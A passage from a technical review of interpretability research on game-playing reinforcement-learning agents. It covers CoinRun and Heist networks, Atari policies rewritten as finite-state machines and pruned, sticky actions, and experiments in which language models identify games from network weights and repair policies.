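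Partial observability therefore made the game harder for the agent without making this network much harder to interpret. It also doesn't prevent researchers from predicting an episode, since they can use the simulator to find out what will come into view next. The maze agent sees its entire maze, yet the step where its network finds a path is also unexplained.

A narrow view could also limit what there is to find. A Sokoban agent can plan to the last push because it sees the whole board at the start. A CoinRun agent can't plan a jump over a pit that hasn't appeared yet, so even a perfect understanding of its network might reveal no planning more than a second or two ahead. Training the same network on the same levels with the whole level in view could test this.

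Partial observability would be a bigger obstacle in an agent that does have memory. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues describe why feature visualisation is especially hard for the recurrent CoinRun agent they studied. A neuron may respond to a sequence of events, so a single picture isn't enough. The agent can also use the game as a kind of memory, for instance by standing in a spot that indicates what to do next, and gradients can't account for this because they can't pass through the game.

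To solve this, they trained a second network that generates realistic sequences of play and lets gradients through. They could then search for sequences that raised or lowered the value estimate, made the agent take chosen actions, or excited one neuron in its memory. Unlike the earlier method, this keeps the search close to pictures the game could show. But the generator may have its own errors, and finding a sequence that excites a neuron doesn't show how the neuron affects later actions.

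### From objects to actions

The 2020 account offers little explanation of the two convolutional and three dense layers that follow the third layer, except that they seem to combine objects. Somewhere in those layers, the network has to use the combination of, for example, a buzzsaw two tiles ahead, a low platform beyond it and the agent's speed to select a jump at the right moment.

The simplified design may have made this part harder. The team put more of the computation into dense layers to leave room for non-visual processing. But dense layers have no spatial layout, so researchers can't tell which part of the screen an activation concerns just by looking at it. The Sokoban networks, by contrast, keep the plan on a board-shaped grid until just before the action.

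The other limit is that most of the attribution explains the agent's value estimate rather than its choice of action, so it doesn't show what makes the agent jump. The method also works for action scores, and the buzzsaw edit shows that at least one value feature also affects behaviour.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the representations of the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) can differ. They trained Procgen agents with separate networks for the actor and critic, and compared each network with an ordinary agent in which the two share most of their layers. The actor's activations contained 23% more information than the ordinary agent's about which action the agent had taken between two frames, and the critic's contained 48% less. The actor's contained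 96% less information that distinguishes consecutive frames from unrelated ones, and the critic's contained 324% more. Both contained more information about future reward.

A critic can need to represent more than an actor does. For example, an agent might inspect parts on an assembly line and accept or reject each one. A perfect actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and its state for one part gives no information about the next. The critic also needs information about the remaining parts, because future reward depends on them.

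The 2020 agent shared all but its last layer between its policy and value outputs, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. They suggest that a researcher who studies only the value estimate could find detailed information about how a level will unfold, even though the policy never uses it. They also raise the possibility that some Procgen policies contain very little information about the future.

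The same trained network can perform very differently depending on how its actions are chosen. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared sampling each action from the network's probabilities with always taking the most probable action (the greedy policy). On unseen CoinRun levels, the sampled policy scored 5.72 out of 10, while the greedy policy scored 3.57, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3.28 earned by random actions. In Miner, another Procgen game, the sampled policy scored about five times as much as random play, while the greedy policy did worse than random.

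Several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect, so a policy might split the probability of one move among several actions. A greedy agent, which always takes the most probable action, could then choose a less probable move. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. In CoinRun this changed the kind of move on 61% of steps, but the score still didn't rise clearly above random. A likelier explanation is that a greedy agent can get stuck repeating something that fails, whereas a random choice eventually frees it, though Keshari did not isolate this mechanism.

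These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, and the gap would probably be much smaller for an agent trained for 2 billion. But the 2020 agent also sampled its actions, and its researchers attributed some of its deaths partly to unlucky sampling. An explanation of such an agent has to get the action probabilities right, because one that predicts only the most likely action could be correct at most steps and still describe an agent that plays quite differently.

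### Agents that ignore the coin

The clearest evidence that the value attributions could mislead came from experiments that moved the coin. The group that introduced the maze agent also trained agents on ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents could still dodge enemies and cross pits, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level unless they happened to bump into it. The agent published in 2020 did the same, even though its interface had shown positive value attributions for coins.

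The group then used the 2020 team's tools on levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. A single feature had seemed to detect coins on ordinary levels, but on these levels coins appeared among the examples for several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one episode that the group followed in full, the value estimate may have reacted slightly to the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view.

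The lead researcher of the 2020 study agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but had reservations about the analysis. The agent was trained on the original game, which has speed squares, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't, so the images were less familiar to the agent than the group had realised. The group had also used the modified levels both to choose the features and to compute the attributions. The old coin feature might still have had some effect on those levels, but too little for the factorisation to select it. A better test would choose the features on ordinary levels and then measure them on the modified ones. That could also show whether the network detects a moved coin less strongly, or detects it just as well but gives it less weight. The lead researcher expected both.

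The 2020 attributions were arithmetically correct. But on ordinary levels, the coin and a long wall both appear at the end, and the 2020 paper had already warned about such cases. If the end of the level should raise the value by 2%, the network can get the same result by adding 1% for each object, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. Attribution shows how the network splits the credit, but only an intervention can show what the agent will do when the coin and the wall are in different places.

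Brown and Young's results suggest why a CoinRun agent might come to value the wall rather than the coin. In their mazes, agents that already valued one feature of a goal learned to value its other features much less than they otherwise would have. If a CoinRun agent learns early to head right until it meets a wall, valuing the coin as well would add almost nothing, so training might do little to attach value to it. But their agents learned two goals one after the other, so it's only a guess that the same thing happens within a single stage of training.

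An agent trained on Ninja, a Procgen platformer with a mushroom at the right-hand end, also responded to the wall. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024) added a module to the agent's network that sorts every frame into one of eight clusters according to the network's internal features. The clusters roughly match skills such as "walk along a ledge and prepare to jump to a higher one", so an episode can be divided into named stretches. The agent entered the cluster for approaching the mushroom when the right-hand wall appeared, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode, it saw the wall without the mushroom and stayed in that cluster while pacing back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

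Fifteen people watched clips from Ninja and two other games and rated whether each cluster consistently showed one skill and whether the skills helped them understand the agent. Average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5.

This is one of the few methods for Procgen agents that covers a whole episode, and it can expose a mistake, as it did with the pacing agent. But knowing that the agent is in its "high jump" cluster doesn't explain how the network decided to jump or when it will switch to another skill. The clusters are also neat partly because Zhang and colleagues trained the module together with the agent, which pulled the clusters tighter, and passed each frame's cluster number back to the policy. A standard visualisation of an ordinary agent's features showed no clear groups, so it's uncertain how far an ordinary agent is organised into skills.

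### Following an agent through a sequence of keys

Of the Procgen agents outside Maze, one that plays Heist has the explanation most like the Sokoban agent's. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, uses the same five-layer network design as the 2020 CoinRun study. This small network learned Heist only with an unlimited supply of levels.

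Negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit, and the thesis tracks them through complete episodes. In one episode, the average activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8, jumping at every pickup. The pattern works something like a map of the remaining places to visit, and the network can recompute it from each new frame because the screen shows which objects are left.

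Interventions support this. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Setting the activations in three arms to zero, which is within their normal range, sent it to the fourth arm in every test. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time. This makes sense if higher activations normally mean that the blue key is already gone. But lowering them made the agent choose the red key about half the time, and the thesis has no firm explanation for that.

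The evidence on how the network turns a target into a move is weaker. Linear probes identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy from the fourth convolutional layer, but they identified the direction to move with at most 67.3% accuracy, from the second dense layer. Probes on the final layer did no better than chance at identifying direction, which is hard to believe because that layer produces the action scores and the agent plays almost perfectly. Probes on the first layer also did no better than chance at identifying the target, although single channels in that layer detected the blue key with over 90% accuracy. Both chance-level results seem more likely to come from badly trained probes than from missing information.

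Most of the detailed results come from a single saved copy of one network, and the roles of individual channels drifted during training. The Heist account explains which object the agent goes for next at each stage of an episode. As with the maze agent, nobody has shown how the network finds the route from one object to the next.

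## Atari agents rewritten as finite-state machines

Unlike the work on CoinRun and Heist, research on some Atari agents has converted the network into a finite-state machine that plays a whole episode and gets the same score. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states, and a table gives the next state for each thing that can appear on the screen. The games in question run identically every time, which greatly limits what the machine can explain, even though it appears to account for a complete episode.

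### From a network to a table

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, started with recurrent agents for six Atari games. In each network, convolutional layers turn an 80×80 greyscale frame into a list of features, and a recurrent layer combines these with 32 numbers of memory. Those numbers can vary continuously, so there is no finite table to write down. The researchers therefore converted the network into a Moore machine, in which every state has one action attached:

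$$a_t = \hat\pi(\hat h_t), \qquad \hat h_{t+1} = \hat\delta(\hat h_t, \hat o_t)$$

Here $\hat h_t$ is the machine's current state and $\hat o_t$ is a symbol that stands for what is on the screen.

To get the states and symbols, they trained two autoencoders, one on the network's memory and one on its visual features. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and these two could use only the values −1, 0 and 1 in the compressed version. They then inserted both autoencoders into the network, so that all its memory and visual features passed through the three-valued codes. The reconstructions weren't perfect, and in four of the six games the researchers trained the altered network further to match the original's action probabilities.

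They then ran the altered network and recorded each state, symbol, next state and action to build the table. A code of 64 three-valued numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible settings, but the Pong agent used only about 380 of them. Finally, a standard algorithm merged states and symbols as long as the machine's actions stayed the same. One Pong machine went from 373 states and 372 symbols to 3 states and 10 symbols and still got the maximum score of 21.

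On artificial memory tasks, where the correct machine is known, Koul and colleagues recovered it in 11 of 12 runs. Results on Atari were less consistent. The converted agents matched the originals in Pong, Freeway and Bowling, and matched or nearly matched them in Boxing. In Breakout, though, the original network scored 773, while the converted versions scored 25 to 85 at first and 377 to 423 after further training. The converted versions never learned to press the fire button after clearing the first wall of bricks, a rare event that the autoencoders reconstructed badly.

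### Why the smallest machine can mislead

Koul and colleagues used the minimal machines to work out how each agent uses its memory. In the Pong machine, a given symbol always leads to the same state, whatever the current state is, so they concluded that the agent reacts only to the current screen. The Freeway and Bowling machines each have only one symbol, so nothing on the screen can affect the action, which makes their policies open-loop. The Freeway agent always presses "up", while the Bowling agent plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching it play.

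The conclusion about Pong is weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent plays a four-step game by going left, left, right, right, while the screen shows A, B, C and D in turn. The full machine is a row of four states. An algorithm that minimizes the number of states can merge them into two, with the rule that A or B leads to "left" and C or D leads to "right". Every move then appears to depend on the screen. One could equally keep the four states and merge the screens into a single symbol, and then no move appears to depend on the screen. Both versions reproduce the game perfectly because no screen comes up twice.

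The same thing can happen with a real table. The Pong table with 373 states and 372 symbols has almost 139,000 cells, and most are probably empty because those combinations never occurred. Koul and colleagues used a 1959 algorithm for incomplete tables, which can fill the empty cells in whatever way merges the most states. The three-state machine therefore shows that an agent without memory could have played those games, but this agent may still have used its memory.

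Later results from the same group support this doubt. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) describes a Boxing machine with 1,097 states in which the next state never depends on the screen. Minimising the machine reduces it to 14 states, and the next state then depends on the screen in every one. Minimising also merges moments that a human player would see as unrelated. One state in the minimal Ms. Pac-Man machine covers the start of the game, a moment with a ghost close by, and a nearly empty maze at the end.

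### One choice and three loops in Pong

Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the full machine and simplified only its diagram. They drew each chain of states without branches as a single arrow labelled with its length, and merged parallel arrows between the same two states. They also straightened out loops that the agent goes round only once, and collapsed the stretches at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. These changes don't affect the machine's behaviour, but they make it easy to find the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the screen.

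In Pong, this reduced a machine with 384 states to a drawing with one decision point. The agent reaches it once for every point it plays, and three loops, each a fixed series of moves, lead away from it and back. Greydanus and colleagues had guessed from saliency maps that their Pong agent had learned something similar, but here the pattern is visible in the machine.

To find out what selects the loop, the researchers compared two frames that led into different loops. They used integrated gradients, as the CoinRun team had done, but started from the second frame instead of from zero. The credit $S_i$ that each pixel $i$ receives then adds up to the difference between the two frames:

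$$\sum_i S_i(o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2)$$

Here $f$ is one of the numbers that the autoencoder computes and then rounds to −1, 0 or 1. The researchers averaged the results over all the numbers that came out differently for the two frames.

The frames were almost identical. Most of the credit went to the ball and the tips of the paddles, and the ball was in a very slightly different place. Pong starts the ball from a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and some of that difference remained when the agent reached the decision point. This explains two of the loops, but Danesh and colleagues do not explain how the third differs.

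Danesh and colleagues used functional pruning to test whether the agent's choices between branches mattered. They removed the least-used branch at a decision point, sent the machine down the most-used branch instead, and played the game again. If the score did not drop, they left the branch out and went on to the next one. In Pong, they could remove every loop but one, and the agent still scored 21. The remaining machine had 271 states and made the same moves whatever was on the screen, although someone who saw only the highlighted ball might conclude that the agent was judging the ball's position before choosing a shot.

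They compare the original agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The temperature determines the route, but the driver would do just as well without checking it.

### Seven games and three control tasks

The researchers repeated the analysis on six more Atari games, all deterministic, using two sizes of autoencoder for each. The table gives the results for the larger size. It lists two decision points for Pong, one of which is presumably in the start-up period that the drawing leaves out.

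| Game | States | Decision points | Left after pruning | Score before pruning | Score after pruning | Decision points in minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 | 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 | 9 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 4 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 | 17 |
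| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 11 |

Removing all the decision points from any of the machines didn't lower its score. The same was true for agents trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm. These agents scored about 10,000 in Ms. Pac-Man and up to 390,000 in Seaquest, so the result isn't explained by weak agents.

The Ms. Pac-Man machine has some of the most branches, but they seem to have little effect on play. The agent took most of them only once, and no transition happened more than four times in an episode. At one decision point, the highlighted region showed whether Pac-Man was in a certain part of the maze and, to a lesser extent, whether a ghost was in another. Pruning that branch did not hurt performance, even though the distinction looks tactical.

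The number of decision points also depends on how finely the researchers divide the memory. With the smaller autoencoder, the Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points instead of 35, and the Pong machine had none. The choice between odd and even rounds may therefore come from the conversion as much as from the network.

The same method gave very different results on three standard control problems, in which the agent receives a few measurements instead of a picture and chance plays a part. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and each episode starts from a random position. Pruning cut the machine from six decision points to two, and it scored a perfect 500 both before and after. The machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until the pole's velocity and angle trigger a switch back to left.

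In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-part arm up to a certain height. The agent's finite-state machine shrank from nine decision points to two, and its score fell slightly, from −77.1 to −80.7. The agent twists the joint one way until the lower part of the arm can't rise any further, then reverses to add to the pull of gravity, building momentum.

Pruning did little to simplify the machines for LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. It reduced the two machines from 195 and 249 decision points to 184 and 230, and lowered each one's score by about 8 points. The distance to the ground was usually the most important measurement, but Danesh and colleagues could not describe the machine concisely.

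The pole in CartPole starts from a different position each time, so no fixed sequence of pushes could balance it, and the agent has to use its observations. This randomness made the agent's finite-state machine easier to interpret, because the choices that remained after pruning were ones the agent needed.

### What the Atari machines explain

Seven agents can play without the screen. Some result like this was inevitable, because in a deterministic game, replaying the actions from any successful episode will succeed again, however the agent chose them. Finding such a sequence requires little skill. For example, *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program that looks for a route in deterministic Frogger by copying the game at every frame and trying each of the five actions.

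Danesh and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that a network won't necessarily learn a fixed sequence just because one exists, and that most of their networks did not, since the machines had branches to prune. That is a fair point, and the pruning is good evidence that those particular branches were unnecessary. But their conclusion that the agents did not use observations for strategically useful purposes goes too far. In a game that never varies, even a network that tracks the ball and moves the paddle to meet it would pass through a long row of states, each with only one successor, so its machine would have no decision points either. To tell this network from one that merely counts steps, a researcher would have to disturb the game, for instance by moving the ball, and see whether the network adjusts.

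The pruned machine is also a different policy from the one the researchers set out to explain. *ReShap* (2026), which builds readable substitutes for trained agents, measures fidelity as the share of states in which the substitute and the original choose the same action. Danesh and colleagues instead used only the score to decide what to prune. Their pruned Pong agent plays the same loop for every point, while the original switched between loops, so the two could have the same score and still choose different actions in many states.

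The unpruned machine does better on prediction because it covers every action of the episode in order, which the Sokoban account can't do. But it covers only situations that came up while the researchers were recording, so it may have no entry for a ball that arrives somewhere new. It also doesn't explain how the weights in the convolutional layers turn the screen into symbols, or why training settled on this sequence of moves and not another.

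### Sticky actions

A game that never repeats itself exactly would make a recording useless. Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions for this purpose. If the agent chooses action $a$ at time $t$, the console executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, usually 0.25. The rule applies at every frame until the new action gets through, so the action starts $k$ frames late with probability $0.25^k \times 0.75$. (Machado and colleagues print this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) The average delay is a third of a frame. An agent that chooses an action every fourth frame misses all four frames only about 0.4% of the time.

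Delays this small make little difference to a player who watches the screen, but they soon put a memorised sequence out of time with the game. Machado and colleagues tested this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for good sequences of actions and repeats the best one it has found. In the deterministic version of Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909 and DQN scored 3,501. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's stayed at about 680.

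This doesn't settle whether the agents that Danesh and colleagues studied were using the screen. Machado and colleagues trained DQN with sticky actions, so its scores show that an agent can learn to cope with delays, but not whether an agent trained without sticky actions would cope. In an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, agents that evolved in deterministic Atari games did significantly worse when mild randomness was added, and agents that had trained with some randomness did better under it. So some Atari agents probably rely on the game repeating itself. Good play doesn't require this, since the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beats the human baseline with sticky actions in both training and testing.

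### When the machine fell apart

Danesh and colleagues tried their method on Atari games with randomness, where it stopped producing readable machines. Episodes shared some states, but most states appeared in only one episode. The researchers suggest that the conversion or the simplifying steps may not be good enough. They also suggest that the method may be working, and that the agent may have stored a huge number of fixed sequences and follow whichever one best matches the situation.

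The second explanation would mean there isn't much of a strategy to find. The first seems at least as likely, because a table is a poor way to write down a simple rule about quantities. On a screen 80 pixels high, a table for the rule "move the paddle towards the height of the ball" needs 6,400 entries to cover every combination of ball and paddle heights, even without the ball's direction. An agent that followed this rule would look in the table like one that had memorised thousands of cases. Researchers could tell the two apart by moving the ball to positions between familiar ones and checking whether the agent's actions changed gradually or jumped from one stored pattern to another. Danesh and colleagues report no such test, and they describe their experience with random games as preliminary.

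Later work shows that chance alone doesn't prevent researchers from extracting a machine. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extracted controllers from recurrent agents in tasks with both chance and hidden information. They point out that the method of Koul and colleagues rounds each number separately, which multiplies the number of possible states, and that its memory can't change at random. Their method chooses directly among a fixed number of memory states. With only three, it came close to the network's performance on most tasks. On the Evade task, the controller succeeded with a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the network.

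Even a three-state controller can be hard to understand. Evade has about 158,000 possible observations, so the controller's table could need some 474,000 entries. Hudák and colleagues achieved their goal of producing controllers whose performance they could calculate exactly, but they treated the network itself as a black box.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted machines directly from network weights. They trained small networks to imitate programs that read and write one square of a grid at a time. In one design, the weights represent the probabilities of moving between states, so the researchers could get a machine by taking the most probable transition in each case. They then proved that these machines add and multiply binary numbers of any length correctly. The Atari machines have no such guarantee for situations outside the recordings.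 But Papazov and colleagues designed their networks to be converted into machines and knew beforehand that a small machine could do the task, whereas nobody knows whether a small machine can play Breakout well.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that recurrent agents in CoinRun and other Procgen games show something similar to the loops in Pong. They had agents play the same level repeatedly without erasing their memory between episodes. Once an agent had adapted to the level, its memory followed the same closed path in episode after episode. When the researchers disturbed the memory or the game, the memory soon returned to that path, which would not happen if the agent were replaying a fixed list of actions. The path describes how the memory changes during an episode, but not what the memory contains or how it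 produces a jump.

### How much randomness explains

Randomness within an episode is an obstacle to the table method, at least in Atari, but it is a much less convincing general reason why Atari and Procgen agents have been harder to explain. The agents in the seven-game table played without randomness, and researchers still can't explain how their networks turn a picture into a move.

CoinRun is an even clearer case where randomness in the game can't account for its agents being harder to explain than Sokoban agents. Both games have random levels but no chance within a level. Cobbe and colleagues describe CoinRun's saws as stationary and its enemies as pacing back and forth.

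Random levels may have helped the Sokoban researchers. No single sequence of moves solves thousands of different boards, so they could not treat a fixed sequence as an explanation and had to look for a mechanism that works on boards the network has never seen. Explaining a CoinRun agent requires the same kind of mechanism. Within a CoinRun episode, the only randomness comes from the agent sampling its actions, and a researcher can replay the episode exactly by reusing the same random numbers.

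## Agents given game variables instead of pixels

Sokoban and CoinRun also give the agent very different inputs. A CoinRun or Atari agent has to work out where things are from a picture before it can decide what to do. Researchers can remove that step by giving the agent the contents of each square, the positions of objects or the numbers in the console's memory. If Atari and Procgen agents are hard to explain because they see pixels, agents trained this way should be much easier to explain.

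### Two versions of the Sokoban board

Bush and colleagues removed vision from Sokoban almost completely by giving the network seven numbers for each square of an 8×8 board, 448 in all. One of the seven is 1, to show the square's state, and the rest are 0. Taufeeque and colleagues used a colour picture in which each square is one pixel, and both groups still found plans in their networks.

The network of Taufeeque and colleagues does take pixels as input, but each square is a single pixel, with no shape to recognise. The network can identify a wall, a box or a target from the pixel's colour alone. Colours are slightly harder to use than symbols, which give the network seven separate numbers for each square. With those seven numbers, a filter can respond only to targets. A filter that reads three colour values has only three weights and a constant to adjust, so it can't treat all seven kinds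 of square independently. Later layers can easily make up for this.

On an Atari screen, an object usually covers several pixels and may change shape as it moves. In DQN's greyscale frames, two objects of different colours can come out the same shade of grey. The network also has to compare frames to get an object's speed. The Sokoban network doesn't have to do any of this processing before it works on the puzzle.

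The two Sokoban studies therefore show that plans appear in agents given symbols or very simple pictures, but they can't show whether researchers could still read a plan if the visual task were harder. Researchers have partly explained the maze agent, which is a better test because its 64×64 picture covers a 25×25 grid, so each square is only about two and a half pixels wide.

### Naming a game from its weights

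Researchers have recently used language models to study small networks that play from game variables instead of pixels. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text and asked which game it was for. Astra, using no tools, answered Breakout with 99% confidence. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), a replication of the study, reports that Astra named the right game for all four networks, which played Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

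These networks played simplified games in the style of MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games that replace the screen with a stack of small grids. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that each grid had a label, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke's code treats the input as five 10×10 grids, or 500 numbers, each of which feeds 32 neurons. If $W_{c,x,y,k}$ is the weight from square $(x,y)$ of grid $c$ to neuron $k$, then

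$$n_c(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{32} W_{c,x,y,k}^2}$$

measures how strongly the first layer is connected to that square. Goedecke drew these values as heatmaps. In Breakout, the agent's grid shows a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves, and in Pac-Man the moving objects trace out the maze. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the four games from these pictures, although one commenter disagreed that they are so obvious.

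*What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) notes that Astra also drew the Pac-Man maze from the weights. The maze may be visible for a reason that has little to do with strategy. Ordinary training changes a first-layer weight only when its input is not zero, so the weights for squares that no object ever enters stay at their starting values. The heatmap therefore partly shows where objects went during training, and two agents with very different strategies could produce much the same maze.

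The evidence is also thin. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the post's experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers, and Astra had one attempt at each of the four games.

Kundu made the test stricter. The new networks played full Atari games, but they read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. A byte might hold the ball's horizontal position, so the network doesn't need to find the ball in an image. All the networks had 128 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and 18 outputs, so their shape didn't reveal which game they played. Kundu trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and pasted each network's 13,586 weights into a prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu told Claude that the network played an Atari game but didn't list any candidates.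 Claude had no tools and five attempts per network.

| Game | Trained agent's score | Score of random play | Correct answers | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.97 | −20.3 | 5 of 5 | 0.84 |
| Freeway | 28.7 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0.65 |
| Breakout | 27.5 | 1.45 | 4 of 5 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 908.8 | 272.3 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |

Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts, whereas guessing among the four games would give about five. It rarely gave Pong, Freeway or Breakout for the wrong network in these attempts, so it wasn't simply repeating a favourite answer. It also recognised Kundu's two untrained networks as untrained, so it didn't see a game in every set of numbers it received.

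In another control, Kundu shuffled the neurons within each hidden layer, which changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes. Claude was right in 6 of 8 attempts. Kundu calls this control close to trivial because Claude mostly looked at which input bytes had large weights, and shuffling the hidden neurons doesn't affect that.

### What Claude recognised

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, Claude noticed that every action involving "up" had a large positive bias. This fits the Freeway agent that Koul and colleagues studied, which always pressed "up".

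For Pong and Breakout, Claude picked out the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to published lists, which it remembered, of what each byte means in each game. For Breakout it chose bytes 99 and 101, which do hold the ball's two coordinates. Of the 30 responses in the experiment, 18 referred to a known memory layout. Claude also found the bytes that stood out in the Ms. Pac-Man network, but it couldn't recall a layout that fitted them, and its most common guess was Breakout.

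Kundu is right that finding the bytes a network depends on counts as reading its weights, while naming those bytes is recall. A stronger control, which Kundu suggests but did not run, would shuffle the input bytes. That would make a remembered list of byte names useless, so the Pong and Breakout answers would probably fail. The Freeway answer might still hold because its main clue is in the output layer.

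Such clues misled Claude on four standard control tasks. The inputs are physical measurements such as the angle of a pole, and the networks have only about 1,500 weights. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to disguise each task, but the padded shape happened to match that of LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on trained networks. When Kundu changed the padding, the new shape matched another benchmark, and Claude gave that answer in 21 of 28 attempts. It was right in all seven attempts in which it noticed that some inputs were unused. In one of these, it reasoned that training never changes the weights of an unused input, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and concluded that the task was Acrobot.

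Correctly naming what a byte stores is not enough to explain how an agent plays. Byte 99 would stand out both in a Breakout agent that follows the ball and in one that predicts where the ball will land. Explaining an episode would require showing how the two layers of neurons combine that byte with the paddle's position and the other inputs to choose each move.

### Repairing a policy and writing a new one

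Both studies also included the task of changing a network, which sounds closer to understanding it. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, warns against treating the experiments as tests of a single ability, since some involved only the printed weights and others involved Python programs.

Astra repaired a policy for a simulated car that stalled on a ramp. It changed 3.5% of the network's weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few neurons, which switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, returning control to the original network. Such an edit requires knowing when the original network fails, but not how it drives the rest of the time.

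Kundu's closest equivalent was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. The trained policy pushed right at every step and never escaped. Claude received the weights, the game's source code and a recording of one episode, and all five of its edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. Each edit turned one neuron into

$$h = \tanh(1000\,v)$$

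where $v$ is the car's velocity. This is close to 1 when the car moves right and −1 when it moves left, even at low speeds. The edit then connected the neuron to the outputs so that the car always pushes in the direction it is already moving. Four of the five edits switched off the rest of the network, and the other one overrode it.

The repaired car is easy to explain because Claude replaced the learned policy with a textbook rule. Claude did the same in LunarLander, where it rebuilt a published landing program from memory and raised the success rate from 0% to 85.6% at best.

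Claude's diagnoses of the faulty policies are more relevant than its repairs. For LunarLander, it said that the network held the lander's vertical speed at zero and barely responded to its height. Kundu checked this and found that the network's preference for firing the main engine changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed but by only 2.0 for each unit of height. The diagnosis comes close to explaining an episode, because a lander that keeps its vertical speed at zero will hover until time runs out. But the policy is unusually simple, and Claude also saw a recording of it hovering, so the diagnosis did not come from the weights alone.

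The models didn't have to understand a trained network to write a new one. Takehi and colleagues report that Astra wrote small networks that outplayed ones trained with PPO for 100 million steps. In the miniature Breakout, Astra's network scored 517.4 and the trained one 15.8. Kundu's version used ordinary Breakout, with console memory as the input. Claude's best network scored 51.2 and its median network 27.1, compared with 27.5 for a PPO network trained for 10 million steps. All of Claude's networks steered the paddle towards the ball, using byte addresses that Claude remembered.

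The Breakout networks make a useful comparison because Claude's have the same architecture as the trained one, and its median network has almost the same score. Anyone can tell that Claude's network moves left because the ball is to the left of the paddle, but the similar score and shared architecture don't show that the trained network works the same way. CartPole, the pole-balancing task, is a more extreme example. Claude's network used six non-zero numbers out of 4,610 and got the maximum score of 500, as did the trained network. Giving agents game variables instead of pixels makes a readable network possible, but nothing in training favors one.

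### Programs and trees over object positions

Other researchers start with a trained network and look for a readable program that behaves like it. Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017), in *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*, recorded a DQN agent playing one game of Pong. A detector turned each frame into the positions of the ball and the two paddles, and a search looked for a short program that would produce the agent's moves from those positions. The result has roughly the form

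$$\text{move} = k_{\text{ball}}\,y_{\text{ball}} - k_{\text{paddle}}\,y_{\text{paddle}}$$

where $y$ is vertical position. If the two coefficients are equal, this is a proportional controller: the further the paddle is from the ball's height, the harder the program pushes it there. In the best program, the paddle's coefficient was slightly larger, and Penkov and Ramamoorthy describe the effect as a small amount of damping.

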